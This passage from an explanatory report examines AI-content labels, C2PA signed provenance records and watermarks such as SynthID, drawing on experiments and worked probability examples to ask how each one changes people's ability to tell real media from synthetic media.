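In the third row, the viewer relaxes too much, assuming 95 percent coverage when the real figure is 33 percent, as the audit found for deepfakes. Total errors are even lower, at 76, because the viewer now rejects far fewer real items. But the viewer also believes 67 fakes instead of 31. If believing a fake is nine times as bad as rejecting a real item, harm rises from about 555 units without labels to about 609 with them.

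Mislabeling hurts the accurate viewer most, who had been accepting nearly every real item. With 15 percent of real items mislabeled, this viewer's errors rise from 99 to 175. At 60 percent coverage, labels stop helping the accurate viewer once more than about 6.5 percent of real items are mislabeled. Labels based on uploaders' own declarations should seldom exceed that rate. Labels from automated detectors might, since detectors have wrongly flagged 15 percent or more of unfamiliar real clips.

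The suspicious viewer still makes fewer errors with these poor labels than with none. But a platform has now labeled 135 real items as AI-made, and everyone else who sees them will see the labels too. A false label on a witness's only recording of an attack does the witness more harm than one viewer's private doubt.

### A label about origin is not a label about truth

The example assumes that viewers want to know only whether AI made an item, but people also use AI labels to decide whether its claim is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* tested how labels affect those decisions with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person saw 24 posts, six for each combination of a real or AI-generated image with a true or false claim, and judged whether the claim was true. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image. A third group saw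 two of the six posts of each kind mislabeled, with some AI images unlabeled and some real images labeled as AI.

The researchers considered several ways that labels might work. Labels might improve judgment by making people think harder, either about every post or only about labeled ones. Or people might simply read "AI-generated" as "false" and a missing label as "true". The results fit this last possibility best.

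People correctly rejected 84.9 percent of false claims with AI images when the images were labeled, and 82.1 percent when they weren't. But labels also made people doubt more of the true claims with AI images and believe more of the false claims with real photographs. The published odds ratios imply that accuracy fell by about five percentage points on the true claims and three on the false ones. Labels had no significant effect on true claims with real photographs.

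Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with d′, a measure of that ability, falling from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. The difference was barely statistically significant. It also depends on the mix of posts, since a quarter of them paired a true claim with an AI image. The researchers couldn't find enough posts of that kind on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. In a feed where few true claims come with AI images, labels would do less harm.

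The increased belief in false claims shown with real photographs is more worrying, because it makes old footage with a false caption, such as the World Trade Center clip from the Netanyahu rumors, more believable. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) quotes Sandra Höltervennhoff, who co-led the experiment, as saying that people "become more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate in their judgments".

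Participants who saw wrong labels relied on them about as much as others relied on correct ones, but people were not confident that labels were accurate. Among those who saw only correct labels, 67.3 percent said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, and 48.9 percent thought some real images had been wrongly labeled, though the questions may have suggested these answers. People who doubt images may come to doubt labels as well. Even so, 75.7 percent of those who saw labels said they wanted them on real platforms.

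*It Works When It Works* found that labels on political images made people think humans had been less involved in making the images, whether or not AI had made them, but didn't change how true people thought they were. This conflicts with the experiments in which labels lowered belief in true claims. These studies used different images and questions, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflict.

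Labeling content as AI-generated may not weaken its influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages about four policy proposals were about equally persuasive whether they carried an AI label, a human-author label or no label. It is reasonable for a label to make little difference to an argument, which a reader can assess without knowing who wrote it, but less reasonable when a video is offered as proof that something happened.

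The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes an experiment in which labels disclosing AI authorship made misinformation in science-related social media posts seem more credible and correct information less credible. This differs from the findings on images, where labels usually lowered belief in false claims.

If the aim is to stop people from believing a falsehood, the evidence favors labeling the falsehood directly. Altay and Gilardi recommend marking false AI content as false, because the "False" label had more than three times the effect of the AI label. It also doesn't flag true items that have AI illustrations. But someone has to check each claim first, which takes longer than detecting an AI generator's mark, and platforms would have to decide what is true in political disputes. An origin label is easier to apply consistently, but it only tells viewers how an item was made, which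 many of them weren't asking about.

### More detailed labels and credit for disclosure

Since bare labels lead people to assume full automation, one remedy is to explain how much AI did. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 people, nearly all undergraduates, AI images with labels of three lengths. The longest described the image, named the AI model and warned that the picture might not represent real events. Participants found the longer labels clearer and more informative, but they found the images no less believable and were no less willing to share them. All the analyzed images were entirely AI-generated, so the experiment couldn't show whether detailed labels protect lightly edited photographs from suspicion, where Altay and Gilardi's results suggest they should help most.

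LeeYouk's system, presented in November 2026, also rewards creators for disclosing their use of AI. Creators record which AI tools they used and why, mark the altered parts of the picture, and can attach the original image and their prompts. Viewers can check this record against an automated detector, look at the creator's past disclosures, and blur the generated regions.

The design responds to a problem that came up in preliminary interviews. A creator who posted about finance had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout and hadn't disclosed it. The creator thought the edits were minor and worried that viewers would take the whole post for AI and scroll past. If many creators reason this way, lightly edited images will go unlabeled, and viewers who see a label will have some reason to expect a complete fake.

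LeeYouk tested a disclosure system with 15 creators, who each uploaded three posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers, who each assessed nine posts. Creators said the disclosures helped them explain what they had done. Viewers used the disclosures and the creators' records to judge whom to trust, and became more aware that images can be partly AI-edited. But viewers who approved of a creator's openness did not always trust what the picture showed. That is sensible, because an honest account of how someone made an image doesn't establish that the event happened.

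A liar could also build trust by disclosing small edits for months, then post one undeclared fake. The test used hypothetical scenarios and willing participants, so it couldn't show how often this would happen or whether creators would disclose without being asked.

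## What signed records of origin and watermarks change

Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. It relies on people who recorded something real and want others to believe them, whereas AI labels depend largely on uploaders admitting that they used AI. The main standard is C2PA, short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which the BBC co-founded with members including Adobe and Microsoft, according to BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*. Software often shows these records to users as Content Credentials.

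### The case for proving what is real

WITNESS took up this idea long before today's generators existed. Its director recalls in Gregory (2026), *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, that the group started this work about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. With the Guardian Project, WITNESS built capture tools, now called ProofMode, and argued that every camera should have a mode to show that a recording is real. It approached Apple around 2016, which Gregory now thinks was too early.

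As generators improve, fakes become harder to catch by eye or with software. But making a picture more realistic doesn't help a forger produce a valid signature, which requires stealing a secret key or tricking a camera. Signed evidence therefore keeps its value even as d′, which measures the ability to tell real from synthetic by looking, falls toward zero.

A signature is also positive evidence that a recording is real, which a detector can't provide by finding no trace of AI. This matters most when someone denies a real event. A signed date can expose old footage with a new caption, such as the footage of red lights that people linked to RAF Lakenheath.

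In *The Verification Crisis*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report that 21 specialists rated detection tools the least effective of five remedies, at about 3.4 out of 7, and preferred provenance standards and regulation. The sample was small, mostly European and recruited partly through referrals, so the survey shows what some informed people think but doesn't establish what works. 小寺 (2026) describes a change in the purpose of the C2PA provenance standard in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a Japanese report on an October conference in Tokyo. People first hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but in wartime Ukraine its main use is becoming to prove that real footage is real.

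### How a C2PA record works

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a protest with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as when it was taken. It then computes a hash of the image data, a short code that changes if even one pixel does, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret key stored inside the camera. The signed package is called a manifest. IBC, the broadcasting trade show, published a paper describing these same elements.

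A newspaper then crops the picture in software that also supports C2PA. Cropping changes the image, so the old hash no longer matches. The software writes a second manifest, which describes the crop, links to the first version, and carries a new hash and the newspaper's signature. A picture that several people edit in this way builds up a chain of manifests.

To check the picture, a reader's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and uses the signer's public key to confirm that the signature is valid. C2PA distinguishes three kinds of record. A normal record has no problems. An incomplete one has a gap, for instance because someone edited the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard. An invalid one shows signs of tampering.

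A signed record of origin is hard to forge but easy to remove. Many platforms compress pictures and discard the attached data when users upload them, and WhatsApp does this by default. Nothing in the picture then shows that it ever had a record. A liar can remove the record on purpose in the same way.

Apple (2026) gives two other reasons for rejecting C2PA in the camera feature it announced in September. It argues that C2PA systems attach their data after capture and that a viewer can't tell if someone in the editing chain has compromised it. The first complaint doesn't apply to every product, since Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes cameras that create a C2PA signature at the moment of capture. The second is fair, because the record's reliability depends on everyone who signs it. Apple's alternative, Apple Reference Image, keeps an unalterable, timestamped photograph of what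 the sensor captured, which viewers can compare with an edited version. Viewers then have fewer parties to trust, but they still have to trust Apple.

### How a watermark differs

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator places in its output so that a tool can detect it later. The most widely used is Google's SynthID. According to Gizmodo, Google uses it across its generative AI products, and OpenAI uses it for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface.

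A watermark is part of the image itself, so it can survive treatment that would destroy an attached record. A video posted on X on September 30, 2026, appeared to show a police officer freeing a bear cub from a highway barrier. The Lead Stories fact-check *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) describes uploading a single still from the post to OpenAI's Verify tool, which found a SynthID watermark showing that the video came from OpenAI's software. A conventional detector had put the likelihood of AI at 92.7 percent. The watermark is much better evidence, since detectors often misjudge real footage and a generator's watermark is unlikely to appear in a file that AI never touched.

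Finding no watermark is weak evidence that an item is real. According to Google's help page, as quoted by Lead Stories, its Gemini assistant could recognize only content from Google's own tools, so it would have missed the mark in the bear video. Google's tool did later trace the fake photograph of a robbed French couple to OpenAI, though perhaps by reading a signed record instead. Suppose half of the clips a fact-checker receives are fake, and the available tools can find a mark in 40 percent of those fakes. If they find nothing in a clip, the chance that it is fake falls only from 50 to about 38 percent. Someone who plans to deceive people can also choose a generator that adds no mark, so the chance is probably higher where deliberate deception is a concern.

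A watermark can also make a real photograph look fake. Apple plans to add SynthID watermarks to most edited images, depending on the edits, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). A witness who removes a stranger's face from a real photograph might then share a picture with an AI watermark. Anyone who wants to deny the event could point to the mark, much as Meta's "Made with AI" label once cast doubt on real photographs.

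### Do signed records improve judgment or only trust?

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) tested signed records of origin on 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw previews of six news articles, three from an outlet widely trusted in their country and three from a less trusted one. In Britain the outlets were BBC News and *The Sun*. The pictures came with no record, only a Content Credentials logo, a summary of the picture's source, date and place, or a full panel that also described how the outlet had checked and edited it.

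On a seven-point scale, trust in the outlet averaged 3.91 without a record. The logo raised it by 0.13 points, the summary by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. People also rated the images as more credible, by 0.77 points with the full panel. The full panel produced the most trust in all three countries, but the logo alone did not raise trust in the American outlets. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail, a barely statistically significant difference. The effects did not vary significantly with age, gender or political views.

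These results can't show whether the records help people tell real pictures from fakes, because every picture was real. They show only that people became more trusting, which is an improvement if the outlet deserves it. Trust rose even though the researchers had to fill in some details themselves and used the same placeholder text for the edits because they couldn't verify the real ones. Participants couldn't check those details, and a reader who never clicks on a real record is in much the same position. A liar might therefore gain trust from a panel that only looks official.

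An older experiment came closer to measuring judgment. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with nine posts containing images or videos. Participants rated their agreement with a claim about each post, first without provenance records and then with them. Five of the claims were true and four were false. About half saw only normal records, while the others also saw some incomplete and invalid ones. The table shows how average agreement changed on a five-point scale.

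| Record on the post | Change for true claims | Change for false claims | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with only normal records | +0.02 | −0.35 | +0.37 |
| Normal, in a feed with mixed records | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 | +0.41 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 | −0.67 |

Normal records improved people's judgment, since belief in false claims fell and belief in true ones held steady or rose. Invalid records worsened it, reducing belief in true claims about twice as much as belief in false ones. Incomplete records lowered belief in true and false claims alike. Only two posts had incomplete records, so that result partly reflects the posts themselves. But one was a real news article that other participants saw with a normal record, and the incomplete record lowered agreement with its true claim by 0.43 points compared with the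 normal one. An honest photographer could get an incomplete record just by using an old editing program.

All participants rated the posts without records first, so some of the change may come from seeing the posts a second time. The researchers deliberately left the three kinds of record unexplained, as a platform might. The false claims involved composite pictures and misleading captions, not AI fakes. So Feng and colleagues measured something close to discernment and Trattner and colleagues measured trust, but neither experiment measured how well people tell synthetic content from authentic content.

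### What signing does to unsigned recordings

If most real recordings had signatures, people would have reason to wonder about the ones that don't. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook, calculate how much. Let π be the share of circulating political recordings that are synthetic, and c the share of genuine ones that have a signed record. A detector catches a share s of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine recordings. If an unsigned recording passes the detector, then by Bayes' rule:

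**chance that it is genuine = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]**

The numerator is the share of all recordings that are genuine and unsigned and get past the detector. The denominator is that share plus the share that are fake and get past it.

If 300 of 1,000 recordings are fake, a strong detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings will pass 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes. With no signing, a recording that passes therefore has a 96 percent chance of being genuine. If 90 percent of the genuine recordings are signed and no fake can get a signature, only 70 genuine recordings remain unsigned. On average, 66.5 of these pass, along with the same 30 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passes has a 69 percent chance of being genuine.

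The only change is that most of the genuine recordings have left the unsigned pile. The fakes and the detector are the same as before. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker detector and for a viewer without one, again with 30 percent of recordings synthetic.

| Genuine recordings with a signature | No detector | Detector that catches 70% of fakes | Detector that catches 90% of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
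| None | 70% | 88% | 96% |
| 50% | 54% | 79% | 92% |
| 90% | 19% | 42% | 69% |

Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as one minus these figures. For a politician caught on an unsigned recording, it rises from 4 to 31 percent in the last column, while for a signed recording it is zero. They consider this difference a strength of the system because it penalizes not signing, and they expect campaigns to respond by signing everything they want people to believe.

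The result assumes that nobody can forge a signature or fool a signing camera, and that viewers know the shares and reason correctly from them. Darapaneni and colleagues doubt the assumption about viewers, since research on fake news suggests that most voters don't update their beliefs this way. The result also assumes a fixed share of fakes, though campaigns and platforms influence it. The accuracy assumed for the detector in the last column is optimistic too, since real detectors have wrongly flagged at least 15 percent of the clips in some collections.

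The formula also assumes that every genuine recording is equally likely to have a signature, whoever made it. Suppose instead that professionals sign everything, so that all 70 unsigned genuine recordings come from bystanders. A viewer who knows this can dismiss an unsigned clip that claims to come from a news agency and judge bystanders' clips separately. If a third of the 300 fakes pose as bystander footage, an unsigned clip presented as a bystander's that passes the strong detector has an 87 percent chance of being genuine. But forgers can adapt, and if all the fakes pose as bystander footage, the chance falls back to 69 percent.

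Signing still reduces the total number of errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 100 fakes, the viewer with a d′ of 1 who knows the true share of fakes made about 99 errors. If 90 percent of the real items are signed, and the viewer trusts those and adjusts the threshold for the rest, the total falls to about 58. But the number of real items this viewer rejects rises from about three to about 31, more than a third of the unsigned ones. The viewer who wrongly believes that half of everything is fake rejects 87 real items instead of 278, but those 87 are nearly all of the 90 unsigned ones. Most people who record real events gain from signing, and the remaining harm falls on those who can't sign.

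### Who is left without a signature

People with older or cheaper phones can't sign a photo or video as they record it unless they install a special tool. Apple's feature works only on the iPhone 18 Pro, and the photographer has to switch it on. Someone who happens to see a police officer kneeling on a man's neck is unlikely to have done that. The feature also doesn't support video, which is often the evidence in such cases. Sony's service for photographers doesn't support video either, as of December 2026.

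Others have good reasons not to sign. A record that links a photograph to a device or a person could help a government find whoever took it. Apple criticizes C2PA for this reason, and Apple's own record certifies only that a real iPhone sensor took the picture during a certain period. A C2PA record doesn't have to include a name, but a frightened witness may not know what it reveals. WITNESS's *Deepfakes, Synthetic Media and Generative AI* lists a report on 14 dilemmas that signing at capture raises for activists and journalists. WITNESS also leads C2PA's work on possible harms.

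Gregory proposes putting the technology in every camera, so that signing no longer depends on money or foresight. This would help with future recordings, but old phones would take years to disappear, and the few remaining unsigned clips would look even more suspicious.

WITNESS also stresses that much online content will never have a traceable origin, and that this raises concerns about equity and human rights. Asking people not to hold a missing signature against a witness would be fairer. As long as few real recordings have signatures, ignoring a missing one is also accurate, because it means almost nothing. If 90 percent of real recordings had signatures, a missing one would be real evidence against a recording, so the request would be harder to justify just when witnesses needed it most.

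A more promising answer is for someone else to vouch for the footage. The BBC has worked on attaching its verification team's findings to the images and videos it publishes, so that readers can see how journalists checked them. A newsroom could then start the signed record for a bystander's clip without revealing who filmed it. This restores some of the clip's lost credibility, but only after an editor has taken an interest in it. Other recordings of the same event can also help, as long as investigators can establish that they are independent.

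### What a signature doesn't settle

A valid signature doesn't rule out a staged scene. Actors can perform a fake arrest in front of a signing camera, and the record will correctly show that a real camera filmed it. A camera can also photograph a screen displaying an AI image. Sony has added a check that uses 3D information to confirm that the subject was a real object and not a flat display, but it doesn't help with actors.

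A photograph with an accurate signed record can also have a false caption. One post in Feng and colleagues' experiment was an authentic photograph of a meteor over a volcano. From the photographer's angle, the meteor seemed to be falling into the crater, and people shared the picture claiming that it had. Calculations showed it had probably come down about 10 kilometers to the north, and the photographer had heard no crash. A signed record of the time and place would have helped with those calculations but would not have replaced them.

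Poynter, a journalism institute, compares Content Credentials to a nutrition label, which lists what is in a product without judging it. Content Credentials can appear on AI-generated images as well as real ones, so a viewer who treats the logo as a mark of truth could believe a properly labeled fake. *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* (Footen, Silverman and Michael, 2026) makes a similar point for broadcasters, arguing that provenance makes sources more transparent and accountable but can't decide for people what to believe.

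### Adoption in late 2026

Camera makers moved first. Leica shipped the first camera with C2PA in 2023, and Sony launched a version for video in October 2025, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, had more than 6,000 members by early 2026, but membership is a poor measure of use, and most people take pictures with phones.

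Apple's entry matters more for that reason, even though it chose its own system. In its product announcement, Apple (2026) says other companies' apps will be able to display reference images on its phones, tablets and computers. But the feature wasn't available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the European Union could view reference images but not take them.

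Platforms are the weak point. Decoder's podcast episode *Reality is losing the deepfake war* (2026) concludes that C2PA is largely failing as a way to label content because few companies use it fully and its data is easy to strip or ignore. It attributes this to mixed incentives, since the same large companies invest in AI generators and profit from distributing the output. Broadcasters also face a technical limit. 小寺 reports that Japanese stations can't send signed records of origin over the air. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* argues that the value of provenance signals depends on both the technology and how companies adopt and govern it, and warns that attackers may exploit the signals' weaknesses.

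The British government is trialing Content Credentials on its own communications, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, published in October 2026. Since February, India has required platforms to embed permanent provenance markers in synthetic content and to prevent people from removing them. But Darapaneni and colleagues still say that little content is signed at capture, so most viewers are near the top row of their model, where a missing signature should hardly matter.

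Watermarks have spread faster among AI companies, because a few firms can add them to everything their tools produce. Fact-checkers already use them routinely. Lead Stories used one to show that the bear cub was fake, and Full Fact did the same with the protester in costume during the French riots. A watermark tool could not have confirmed that a real video was genuine.

### Five interventions compared

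The table summarizes the likely effect of each intervention on people's judgments of whether content is synthetic. A lower threshold means that people call more things synthetic. The rows for warnings and training are based on experiments, and the row for AI labels is partly based on them. The last two rows are based mostly on reasoning, because neither experiment on signed records included AI fakes.

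| Intervention | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings about fakes | No clear gain | Falls | Probably fewer | More |
| Training with example images | Rises, but the gain may fade within weeks | Little change or a slight fall | Fewer | About the same, though a small rise is possible |
| AI labels | Rises if most fakes have labels and few real items do | Falls for labeled items, rises for unlabeled ones | Fewer among labeled fakes, more among unlabeled ones | Fewer for unlabeled real items, more for mislabeled ones |
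| Signed records | Rises for signed items | Rises for signed items, falls for unsigned ones as signing spreads | Fewer as signing spreads | Fewer for signed items, more for unsigned ones |
| Watermarks | Rises for fakes from generators that add a mark | Falls for marked items, should barely change for others | Fewer among marked fakes | Rare, but more likely if ordinary edits add a mark |
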